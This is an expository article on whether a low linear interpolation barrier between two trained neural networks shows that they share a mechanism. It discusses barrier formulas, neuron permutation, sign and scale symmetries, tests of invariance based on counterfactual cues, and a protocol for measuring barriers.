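# Does a low interpolation barrier show that two neural networks share a mechanism?

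## Barriers, mechanisms and the two claims

Linear interpolation compares two trained neural networks by mixing their weights. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of the data. If two networks have the same layers, with the same number of neurons in each, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. One can therefore average the two sets of weights, in any proportion, and run the result as a network.

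Averaging two good networks often produces a useless one, but sometimes the result works as well as the originals. Some researchers take this difference as evidence that networks that average well solve the task by the same mechanism and networks that average badly do not. These are two separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### The linear path and the barrier

Call the weights of the two networks A and B. The linear path between them is the set of weight settings (1 − t)A + tB, where t runs from 0 (network A) to 1 (network B). At t = 0.5 every weight is the plain average of its two counterparts. Write L for the loss on some chosen dataset. The interpolation barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the path exceeds the weighted average of the two endpoint losses:

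barrier(A, B) = max over t of [ L((1 − t)A + tB) − ((1 − t)·L(A) + t·L(B)) ]

The formula comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). As an invented example of a loss curve, suppose that network A has a loss of 0.20, network B has a loss of 0.40, and someone measures the loss at three points between them.

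| t | Loss on the linear path | Weighted average of the endpoint losses | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The barrier is the largest excess, which is 0.80 at the halfway point. A barrier can never be negative, because the excess is zero at both ends by construction.

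An earlier formula in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint values at every t. The two formulas agree when the networks are equally good, but can differ when one is better. If the loss rose in a straight line from 0.20 to 0.40, the weighted formula would give a barrier of zero and the plain one a barrier of 0.10, even though no point on the path is worse than the worse endpoint.

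Two networks are linearly connected when their barrier is near zero on a stated dataset. The definition includes the dataset because the same two networks can have no barrier on one set of images and a large one on another. The usual term in the literature is "linear mode connectivity", where a mode is a weight setting at which training has settled. A connected region, often called a "basin" in the literature, is a set of weight settings that are linearly connected to one another.

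### How a question about geometry became one about mechanism

Researchers used to take high loss on the straight line between two trained networks as a sign that good solutions sit in separate valleys. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and found high test error along the line between them. For VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, error reached 90% in the middle of the line, the same as random guessing. For two residual architectures, it peaked at 80% and 66%.

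Garipov and colleagues then let the path bend. They fixed the two endpoints, put a movable corner between them, and repeatedly picked a random point on the resulting two-segment path and shifted the corner to lower the loss there. The loss was nearly constant along the finished path. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) also reported essentially flat paths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along their path, the error was already as low as when they combined the two endpoints. This suggests that networks connected by a low-loss path can still compute different functions.

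Curved low-error paths connect so many pairs of networks that finding one does little to distinguish one pair from another. Straight ones are rarer, and Frankle and colleagues used them to study when the randomness of training stops affecting where a network ends up. They trained one network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random data order and image alterations. They then measured the error along the straight path between the two trained copies, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

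With k = 0, so that the copies shared only their starting weights, every network except a small one for handwritten digits failed the test, and the error on the path rose to the level of guessing. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 passed after 2,000 steps of shared training, 3% of the run, and VGG-16 passed after 1.5%. ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, needed 20%. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues also gave every pair of copies a full-length run after the fork. The results did not change, so the late copies did not stay connected merely because they had less time to drift apart. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that copies become linearly connected once they fork late enough, so a low barrier can come from shared training.

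Networks without common ancestry usually have high barriers, and Entezari and colleagues proposed a harmless explanation based on symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines symmetries, in the strictest sense, as changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same on every input. The best-known symmetry is permutation, which reorders the neurons in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights.

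A network with two hidden neurons illustrates the problem this causes. Each neuron multiplies the input x by its incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its neuron's outgoing weight. With incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), the output is x. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1), but the output is still x. Halfway between these two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero. The two networks compute the same function, but there is a large barrier between them only because their neurons are in a different order.

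The remedy is to align the networks before interpolating, by applying symmetries to network B that bring its weights as close as possible to those of A. For permutations, this means pairing each neuron in A with the neuron in B that has the most similar weights, or that responds most similarly to the same data, and then reordering B's neurons to match. The numbers of possible orderings for each layer multiply together, and a single layer of ten neurons already has more than 3.6 million (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*). Finding the best match across all layers by comparing weights is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), so practical algorithms work layer by layer and find a good match that may not be the best.

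Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, in wide enough networks, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to one set, and that for any two members of that set, some reordering of neurons brings the barrier close to zero. They proved this only for an untrained network with one hidden layer and random weights. Their evidence for trained networks was indirect. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, barriers between independently trained networks looked much like barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network, as expected if separate training runs produce networks that differ in little more than the order of their neurons.

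Direct evidence came with *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which reported the first zero barrier between two independently trained residual networks. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, point out that this result needed layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, and networks 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline. *REPAIR* (2022) extended such results to networks with other kinds of normalization or none, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extended them to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by using other symmetries besides permutation. The conjecture does worse at ordinary widths. In Kiss and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiments, networks at one and two times the standard width still had large barriers after alignment.

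Connecting networks in pairs is also different from connecting a whole set at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence supports only the pairwise claim, under which network B may need one reordering of its neurons to connect to A and a different one to connect to C. Nobody had yet shown that one reordering per network puts them all in a single connected region.

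If the conjecture held in full, barriers would seem to be no guide to mechanism, because alignment would remove nearly all of them. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) suggested instead that earlier studies may mostly have compared networks that worked alike, since networks trained in the usual way on the same data tend to pick up the same cues. When they trained networks to rely on different cues, they found barriers that reordering neurons did not remove. They also noted that, given enough weights, some continuous low-loss path joins any two networks that fit the data, however differently they work, so the existence of a curved path is not a test of shared mechanism.

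At about the same time, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers between networks that no one had deliberately trained to differ. Their text classifiers started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same data, with only the random seed changed. The classifiers still ended up in separate connected regions, and these regions corresponded to different ways of handling unfamiliar sentences, such as judging by shared words or by grammatical structure.

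### Three senses of a shared mechanism

In the literature, saying that two networks "solve the task the same way" can mean at least three things: that they compute the same function on all inputs, that they have the same invariances, or that they carry out the same internal computation.

Suppose a set of photographs shows every boat on water and every plane in the sky. One network classifies them by the shape of the object and another by the background. Both score perfectly on these photographs and on new ones from the same source. But if a plane is pasted onto a picture of the sea, the shape network classifies it as a plane and the background network classifies it as a boat. These two networks differ in all three senses, but not every pair of networks for this task does.

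Suppose two networks both classify images by shape. Replacing the background raises the loss of neither, and replacing the object raises the loss of both. The networks therefore have the same invariances, meaning roughly that one can alter the same attributes without raising either network's loss. Lubana and colleagues call this mechanistic similarity. Two such networks may still classify a particular seaplane differently, in which case they compute different functions. But networks that give the same output on every possible image must have the same invariances, because their losses are also equal on any altered image. Whether two networks count as mechanistically similar also depends on which attributes one tests, since two networks that both ignore the background may respond differently to changes in colour.

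*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Suppose two shape networks give the same output on every image, but one never computes anything about the background, while the other computes a background score in its middle layers and multiplies it by zero in the last one. They share a function and all invariances, but their internal computations differ. This could matter in practice, because a little further training of the last layer might make the second network's output depend on the background, while the first network has no background score for that layer to use.

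*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proves a case of this kind for two small systems of noisy on-off units. In one system, each of four units reads the other three. In the other, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it. With suitably chosen noise, both systems return their input two steps later with the same probability, about 0.578, whatever state they start in, so no test that compares inputs with outputs could tell them apart.

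How much two networks must have in common to share a mechanism depends partly on how finely one describes them. Described weight by weight, hardly any two networks would share a mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a coarser description and examines whether two models implement the same high-level algorithm. Two networks might implement the same algorithm with slightly different numbers and disagree on borderline images, so a shared algorithm need not mean an identical function.

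### The two claims

Once "share a mechanism" has one fixed sense, the two claims are plain conditionals.

- The necessity claim: if two networks share a mechanism, then they have a low barrier.
- The sufficiency claim: if two networks have a low barrier, then they share a mechanism.

A researcher relies on the necessity claim when concluding from a high barrier that two networks work differently, and on the sufficiency claim when concluding from a low barrier that they work alike.

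Lubana and colleagues put forward only the necessity claim, as a conjecture about two networks that both reach a low loss on a dataset. They conjecture that if the networks "cannot be linear mode connected (up to architectural symmetries)", they "must be mechanistically dissimilar". Equivalently, if two such networks share a mechanism, in the sense of having the same invariances, then some symmetry applied to one of them brings the barrier close to zero, which is the necessity claim for barriers after alignment.

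The words in brackets make the conjecture harder to apply, because C asserts that a suitable symmetry exists. A successful alignment proves C, but a failed one does not disprove it, since the algorithm may have missed a better match or searched only permutations when the networks differed by some other symmetry. A high barrier after alignment therefore shows only that a particular search did not find a suitable symmetry. Concluding "not C", and so that the mechanisms differ, requires a further argument that the search was good enough.

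The conjecture is also unproven for the networks people use in practice. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* uses the word "demonstrate" in its abstract, but in the body it labels the statement a conjecture, derives it for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and otherwise supports it with experiments. Later citations do not always keep this distinction. For example, *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes the implication as already proved.

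The strength of each claim also depends on the sense of "mechanism". Networks with the same function have the same invariances, but many pairs of networks have the same invariances and different functions. The necessity claim is therefore stronger when it concerns invariances, because it covers more pairs. It then requires any two networks that go by shape and ignore the background to be connected after alignment, however often they disagree about individual pictures. A shorter list of attributes makes it stronger still. The sufficiency claim is strong even if a low barrier has to guarantee only the same invariances, but it is much stronger if a low barrier has to guarantee the same function.

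Neither claim implies the other, since each is the converse of the other. A simple case in which only one holds replaces the image classifiers with a linear model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ records the shape and x₂ the background. In the training photographs, shape and background always agree with the correct answer, so x₁ = x₂ = y. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape and the weights (0, 1) use only the background, and both fit perfectly. On the linear path between them, the weights are (1 − t, t) and the output is (1 − t)y + ty = y, so the loss is zero throughout. The sufficiency claim fails here because the two connected models use different features. The necessity claim cannot fail, because every pair of perfect solutions to this problem is linearly connected. Lubana and colleagues make the same observation about linear systems in their conclusion and state that their claims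 do not exclude a linear connection between networks with different mechanisms.

Interpolating between the network with two hidden neurons and its reordered copy, without aligning them, gives the opposite case. The two networks compute the same function but have a high barrier between them, so the necessity claim fails. The sufficiency claim holds for these two networks because the only pairs with a low barrier are each network paired with itself. Alignment removes this counterexample. A pair that shared a mechanism and still had a high barrier under every symmetry would be a counterexample to the conjecture itself.

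Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't support the other unless an experiment tests for both kinds of failure. Juneja and colleagues' results on text classifiers are evidence for both claims, at least as tendencies. Classifiers that behaved alike on specially built test sentences were mostly connected, as the necessity claim predicts. Those that behaved differently were mostly disconnected, which is the contrapositive of the sufficiency claim.

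## Measuring the barrier and testing the mechanism

Testing either claim requires measuring the barrier between two networks and separately checking whether they share a mechanism. Neither measurement has a standard procedure, and the choice of procedure can make a high barrier look low or make networks with different mechanisms look alike.

### Loss, accuracy and the choice of data

The barrier formula uses loss, but many papers report accuracy, and the two can give different barriers. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose two endpoints assign the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every image, and their midpoint assigns it 0.6. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the loss barrier is about 0.4. But the midpoint still classifies every image correctly, so the accuracy barrier is zero.

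Lubana and colleagues plot accuracy, which is bounded, because loss can grow without limit on images from which they have removed the useful features. But accuracy stops falling once a network is guessing at random, so two paths that reach that point look equally bad even if their losses differ greatly. Accuracy barriers are also hard to compare between tasks, since a ten-point drop is modest for a network that starts at 95% but removes most of the accuracy of one that starts at 15%. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) therefore proposes a normalized barrier that takes test accuracy into account.

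Some papers simplify the definition further. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) defines the barrier as one minus the lowest accuracy on the path. This is harmless there because all 50 networks are about 99% accurate, so the shortcut overstates the barrier by only about 0.01. For two networks with 70% accuracy, it would give a barrier of 0.30 even if accuracy stayed constant along the path.

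Whether two networks count as connected can depend on whether the barrier is measured on training or test data. Frankle and colleagues found essentially the same barriers in training and test error for their three smaller networks, but slightly higher barriers on training images for their two ImageNet classifiers. Copies of one of these classifiers, Inception-v3, were connected on test images if they forked after 16% of training, but were not connected on training images at any fork point tried.

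Shifted data can change the measured barrier more. In Juneja and colleagues' experiments, loss on ordinary test sentences peaked along the path between two text classifiers with different strategies, but loss on the specially built sentences had no matching peak.

### How many points, and what counts as low

The barrier is a maximum over infinitely many points, but in practice researchers test only a few. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced points, and Juneja and colleagues used steps of one tenth. On a fixed set of examples, coarse sampling can understate the barrier by missing the peak, but it can't overstate it. The risk is usually small because barriers typically peak at the midpoint, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* notes.

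Kiss and colleagues found, however, that after alignment, test accuracy often rises slightly just inside each endpoint before it falls toward the middle of the path. They aligned 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths and tested 25 points per path. In the widest of the networks below, the peaks were at roughly t = 0.1 and t = 0.9.

| Width, relative to standard | Average gain after alignment | Average gain without alignment |
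|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.05 points | −0.04 points |
| 8 times | 0.12 points | −0.04 points |
| 16 times | 0.18 points | −0.07 points |

For these figures, Kiss and colleagues chose the mixing proportion on training data and measured the gain on test data. At one and two times the standard width, the peaks were negligible. Moving the same distance toward random weights gave no gain either, so the direction toward another trained network matters.

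A path sampled only at quarter points would miss these peaks. Missing them doesn't affect the ordinary barrier, which depends on the worst point, but it does affect any measure that uses the best point. The peaks can also be larger in less accurate networks. After Kiss and colleagues deleted 95% of the weights, which cut accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%, the gain was about 1.5 points.

The predictions give little evidence that such a gain comes from combining what the two networks have learned. At 16 times the standard width, the mixture near network A corrected about 60 of A's errors per 10,000 test images. Network B classified about 41 of those images correctly, but an unrelated third network classified about 39 correctly. Kiss and colleagues suggest that mixing in B sharpens A's decisions without transferring B's own answers.

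When they used the test data to pick the best point on each path, even their random directions showed a gain of about 0.03 points. The most extreme of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true extreme. The barrier is also an extreme value, so noise inflates it in the same way.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* describes the usual threshold for a low barrier as the sampling noise of the loss estimate. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 images, but 1.3 points on 512. The two-point threshold of Frankle and colleagues is thus well above the noise with 10,000 images but barely above it with 512. Juneja and colleagues used the same 512 examples at every point on a path, which removes part of the noise because an unusually hard sample raises the loss everywhere on the path.

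A paper may call networks "connected" because the barrier between them is low, or only because alignment reduced it. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* calls networks "essentially linearly connected" if alignment significantly reduces their barrier, even if some of it remains.

### The convexity gap

The ordinary barrier compares the path with its endpoints, so it can miss a hill that lies between two dips. Juneja and colleagues introduced the convexity gap to catch such hills. It is the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the linear path:

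gap(A, B) = max over all points P and Q on the linear path of barrier(P, Q)

The whole path is one of these sub-segments, so the gap is never smaller than the ordinary barrier. A hypothetical loss curve shows how it can be larger.

| t | Loss | Excess over the line from t = 0 to t = 1 | Excess over the line from t = 0.25 to t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |
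| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | – |

The ordinary barrier is zero because no point on the path is worse than the endpoints. The convexity gap is 0.25 because there is a hill between the two best points on the path. If each network trained a little further, it might move into the dip on its side of the hill, and the two networks would then have an ordinary barrier too.

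Juneja and colleagues grouped their classifiers by pairwise gap and compared each classifier's position between the groups with its accuracy on the specially built sentences. The correlation was stronger with the gap (−0.65, even with only 256 examples per measurement) than with the ordinary barrier (−0.49). The plain distance between the two sets of weights also separated the groups well, so anyone who reports a barrier or a gap should report this distance too.

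### More than two networks

Pairwise connections do not guarantee that a whole set of networks averages well. Three networks can have flat paths along all three sides of a triangle and a high loss in its middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for a set of networks W₁ to Wₙ. For all non-negative proportions a₁ to aₙ that add up to 1, it requires

L(a₁W₁ + … + aₙWₙ) ≤ ε + a₁L(W₁) + … + aₙL(Wₙ)

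where ε is a small tolerance. With two networks this reduces to a barrier of at most ε. With three, a cheap first check is to measure the loss of their plain average.

There is limited but encouraging evidence that reordering can connect a whole set of wide networks at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* found that aligning two networks to an unrelated third one also lowered the barrier between the two, more so at greater widths. It also found that a reordering that connects two trained networks connects their earlier versions at each step of training.

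*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) conjectures that solutions form a star domain, an arrangement between pairwise and full joint connectivity. At least one hub network connects to every other solution after reordering, but the others need not connect to one another. The conjecture covers networks that are somewhat too narrow for all mixtures of solutions to work.

Such a star would be hard to reconcile with both claims. Suppose that the hub H connects to A and to B. By the sufficiency claim, A and B each have the same invariances as H, and therefore as each other. By the necessity claim, some symmetry must then connect A and B. If none does, at least one of the claims is false. This conflict can arise because two networks that each have a low barrier with H need not have a low barrier with each other.

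### Testing for invariances

The barrier cannot be used to check what it shows about mechanism, so testing either claim requires a comparison that does not use the weights. Lubana and colleagues base their comparison on a model of how the data are generated. Each example comes from a list of attributes z = (z₁, …, zₘ), such as shape and background, which vary independently. A generating process turns the list into an image and a label, and one can recover the list from the image. The four definitions below use Uᵢ(α) for an intervention and D for the dataset.

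- A unit intervention Uᵢ(α) sets attribute zᵢ to the value α and leaves the others alone. Applying it to an image x means recovering the attributes, changing one, and generating a new image, the counterfactual E(x; Uᵢ(α)).
- A network is invariant to Uᵢ if the change does not raise its loss on average: L(D) = average over α of L(E(D; Uᵢ(α))).
- Two networks A and B are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. If I(A) is the set of listed interventions to which A is invariant, the condition is I(A) = I(B).
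- Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path if they have a low loss, and the path has no barrier, on every counterfactual dataset that the listed interventions produce.

For the boats and planes, the list might contain one intervention on shape and one on background. The shape network has I = {background} and the background network has I = {shape}, so they are mechanistically dissimilar. Mechanistic connectivity, read literally, is a demanding condition, because two networks that both rely on the background are similar, but neither keeps a low loss when the background changes. The barrier on each counterfactual dataset is the useful part of the condition for comparing such networks.

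In real photographs it is hard to change one attribute and nothing else. Lubana and colleagues get around this by adding an artificial cue. In their version of CIFAR-10, a box of three by three pixels appears at a position that depends on the class. In another dataset, each CIFAR-10 image sits next to a picture from a set of clothing images, and the clothing item gives away the class. Networks learn such simple cues readily. Four test sets then show what a network uses:

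- cue present: the image and the cue both indicate the correct class;
- cue removed: only the image is left;
- cue randomized: the image is intact, but the cue no longer matches the class;
- image randomized: the cue is intact, but the image comes from another class.

Two of their CIFAR-10 networks show how to read the scores. One was trained only on a small set of images without boxes. The other was trained first on data in which 60% of the images had boxes, then briefly and with small steps on images without them.

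| Test set | Trained without boxes | Trained with boxes first |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 47.4% | 98.7% |
| Cue removed | 47.5% | 75.8% |
| Cue randomized | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| Image randomized | 9.7% | 90.1% |

The first network is not very accurate, but it ignores the box. Its accuracy is the same in the first three rows and drops to chance when the image changes. The second network is more accurate on clean images, so a test that only removed the cue might suggest that it had learned to classify objects properly. The last two rows show that its predictions follow the box whenever one is present. Randomizing a cue shows whether it overrides the image, while removing it only shows whether the network can classify images without it.

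### Limits of the definition

Whether two networks count as mechanistically similar depends on which interventions are tested. With no interventions, all networks count as similar. Adding an intervention can reveal a difference between networks that previously counted as similar, but it cannot overturn a difference already found. A finding of similarity therefore holds only for the attributes tested so far.

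Invariance is also all-or-nothing. Measured losses are rarely exactly equal, so researchers have to choose a tolerance, which the definition does not supply. The size of a change beyond that tolerance makes no difference, so a network that loses five points when the cue changes and one that loses sixty can count as similar because both lack the invariance.

Under this intervention, the definition also does not distinguish networks that follow a cue from networks that go against it, because neither kind is invariant to the cue. One variant of Lubana and colleagues' training method, applied to the clothing dataset, produced networks that had learned to go against the cue, with 71.3% accuracy without it and 20.1% with it. The accuracy scores show the direction of the dependence, which is a good reason to report them along with the verdict on invariance.

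Testing one attribute at a time is also a problem. Lubana and colleagues justify this by arguing that a network invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together. But their proof assumes that the output stays the same on every input, including inputs already altered by another intervention, while their definition of invariance compares only average losses on one dataset.

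Suppose that three attributes all indicate the class in the training data, and a network takes a majority vote among them. Altering any one attribute does not raise the loss, because the other two outvote it. Testing the attributes one at a time therefore makes the network appear invariant to all three, although it uses nothing else. Altering two at once raises the loss and reveals the dependence. When several cues in a dataset agree, randomizing them in combination is worthwhile.

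### Why internal circuits do not settle the matter

Looking inside the networks might avoid these problems. A common method is to search for a circuit, a small subset of the connections between a network's components that is enough to perform a task. If each network had only one circuit for each task, one could compare A's circuit with B's.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a single network can yield many circuits. They studied GPT-2, an early language model, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. Their search finds a circuit by learning which connections to keep and setting all others to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

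The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and both solved the task perfectly. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appeared in either. Twenty searches without a penalty produced circuits that shared 20 connections out of 6,560. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

The circuits may not be separate, complete mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below guessing, even though the rest of the network still contained over 90% of the second circuit, which works perfectly alone. The remaining connections evidently interfere with one another. A search that optimizes for task accuracy might therefore assemble a solution that the intact network does not use in that form. Chen and colleagues maintain that these circuits are active in normal operation and causally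 relevant, but that none of them is *the* mechanism.

How much the circuits vary also depends on how much of the network's behaviour they must reproduce. With another search method, circuits that only had to pick the right name overlapped by as little as 6%. When they had to match the network's probabilities for all possible next words, the lowest overlap was 34%. The stricter requirement narrows the choice of circuit, but different circuits can still meet it.

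Low overlap between a circuit from A and a circuit from B is therefore not evidence of different mechanisms by itself, because two circuits from A may overlap just as little. One would need to run several searches per network and find clearly lower overlap between the networks than within each one.

### A minimal protocol

A barrier measurement that is meant to bear on mechanism needs at least the following.

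1. Choose endpoints with equal loss on the dataset in question. Otherwise the two barrier formulas disagree, and a difference in general quality can pass for one in mechanism. Juneja and colleagues had to deal with this objection, because their two main groups of classifiers also differed slightly in ordinary accuracy, at 84.4% and 83.9%.

2. Measure control pairs of the same architecture and width. Two copies that forked late in training show what a low barrier looks like. A network and a randomly reordered copy of itself test the alignment method, which should bring that barrier to zero. Independent runs of one training recipe show how large a barrier arises when nobody has tried to change the mechanism. Width has to match because, as *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports, simply widening networks improves their average until it performs as well as the originals, with no reordering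 at all.

3. Plot loss and accuracy along the path before and after alignment. Use about 25 points and the same examples at each, and recompute any normalization statistics for the interpolated networks, as *REPAIR* does. Unaligned barriers alone are a poor guide. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, they ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 across 1,225 pairs of networks that the paper considers functionally equivalent.

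4. Score both endpoints and the midpoint on all four counterfactual test sets. If the endpoints respond differently and the aligned barrier is low, the pair is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. If they respond alike and the barrier stays high, the pair counts against the necessity claim, unless the alignment missed a suitable symmetry. The midpoint is there because a path can be flat on ordinary data and still pass through networks that use other cues. If the endpoints have equal scores on a counterfactual set and the midpoint does worse, there is an accuracy barrier on that set which the ordinary test data did not reveal.

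## High barriers from permutation, sign and scale

If two networks compute the same function, a barrier between them can't come from a difference in behaviour. Such pairs are easy to build, and most of the examples below need only one or two neurons.

The pair (a, b) denotes a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. The earlier two-neuron example uses ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons, which turn the input x into b·relu(ax), where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. A tanh neuron outputs b·tanh(ax) instead, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. The network's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs.

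| What differs | Network A | Network B | Both compute | Halfway network computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the neurons | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) | x | 0 |
| Sign (tanh) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | tanh(x) | 0 |
| Scale, factor 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 1/2) | relu(x) | 1.125·relu(x) |
| Scale, factor 10 | (1, 1) | (10, 1/10) | relu(x) | 3.025·relu(x) |
| One neuron split in two | (1, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 1/2), (1, 1/2) | relu(x) | 0.875·relu(x) |

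In the earlier example of the reordered pair, the output at point t on the linear path between the two networks is (1 − 2t)²x, which shrinks to zero at the halfway point and returns to x at t = 1.

### Sign flips

Negating a tanh neuron's input and output weights doesn't change its function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two minus signs cancel. The linear path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), where the neuron outputs zero for every input. Reordering neurons can't avoid this, since there is only one. ReLU neurons lack this symmetry, because relu(−z) is not −relu(z). A layer of ten tanh neurons has 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion weight settings compute the same function.

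Sign flips also matter in some transformers. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes a small experiment on two models with about ten million weights each, trained on the WikiText dataset for 1,000 steps from different starting weights. Both use RMSNorm, which divides a vector of signals by its root-mean-square size. That size stays the same when some of the signals change sign. Sign flips belong to a larger family of rotations that such networks allow. The peak barrier in loss was 1.68 before alignment, 0.66 after permutation alone, and 0.42 after permutation with sign flips. Leaving out sign flips therefore made the barrier more than 50% higher, although this result comes from a single pair of lightly trained models.

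### Scale

For any positive c, relu(cx) = c·relu(x). One can therefore multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weight by c and divide its outgoing weight by c without changing the output. Halfway between (1, 1) and (c, 1/c), the weights are (1 + c)/2 and (1 + 1/c)/2. Their product is the slope of the output for positive x:

slope = (2 + c + 1/c)/4

If the correct output at x = 1 is 1, the squared error at the halfway point is about 0.016 for c = 2 and 4.1 for c = 10. For c = 1.1, the slope rises by only 0.2%. In this example, a scale mismatch has to be fairly large to produce a noticeable barrier.

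In the split pair, network B uses two half-strength neurons to do what A does with one. Halfway between the networks, the neurons are (1, 3/4) and (1/2, 1/4), so the slope is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. B's two neurons are identical, so the slope is 0.875 under every permutation.

Rescaling removes this barrier completely. Change B's first neuron to (s, 1/(2s)), which leaves B's output as it was. The slope at point t is now

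(1 − t)² + t² + t(1 − t)(s + 1/(2s))

This equals 1 for every t exactly when s + 1/(2s) = 2, which holds for s = 1 + 1/√2, or about 1.707. Even a perfect permutation search would leave a barrier between these two networks, so anyone who relied on the necessity claim would wrongly conclude that they work differently.

### How large a scale barrier can get

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that barriers from scale have no upper limit, even in large networks. The proof assumes a ReLU or similar function between the last two layers of weights, a squared-error loss, and at least one weight setting that fits the data perfectly. Under these conditions, for any number, however large, there are two perfect solutions with a point on the straight line between them where the loss exceeds that number. Rescaling the last two layers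 produces such a pair, so both solutions compute the same function. Under one extra condition, the barrier stays above the chosen number however the neurons in the last hidden layer are reordered. The proof does not establish whether also reordering earlier layers could lower the barrier.

Zhao and colleagues also show that if the weights are bounded, so is the barrier between copies that differ by this rescaling, though the bound need not be small. For example, no weight in (2, 1/2) or (1/2, 2) exceeds 2, but the slope rises from 1 at either point to 1.56 halfway between them.

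Two rescaled copies of a network are always joined by a curve along which the function stays the same. The curve from (1, 1) to (c, 1/c) is (cᵗ, c⁻ᵗ), and the product of its two weights is 1 for every t. Zhao and colleagues give a general recipe for such curves and use their curvature to bound how far the straight path is from weights with the endpoints' loss. If the curvature is at most κ and the endpoints are a distance d apart, every point on the straight path is within roughly κd²/8 of such weights, provided that κd is small. For c = 2, κ is about 0.71 and d is about 1.12, which gives a bound of 0.11. The true distance at the halfway point is about 0.08. For c = 10, the endpoints are about 9 apart, and κd is too large for the bound to apply.

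Reordering neurons can change a solution in ways that continuous symmetries, such as rescaling, cannot. Zhao and colleagues analyse networks of l layers with no activation functions and with square, invertible weight matrices. The zero-loss solutions form 2ˡ⁻¹ separate pieces, whatever the width. Continuous symmetries keep a solution within its piece, but a reordering can move it to another. If each layer has at least two neurons, some reordering puts any two solutions in the same piece, where a path of zero loss joins them. That path may be curved, so the result does not show that the two solutions are linearly connected.

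### When equal functions imply matching weights

If networks that compute the same function could differ only by reordering, sign flips and rescaling, a perfect alignment would make their weights identical and the barrier between them zero. A theorem that a list of symmetries is complete for some kind of network therefore also proves the necessity claim for that kind, as long as "shared mechanism" means computing the same function. The theorem does not cover networks that share only their invariances.

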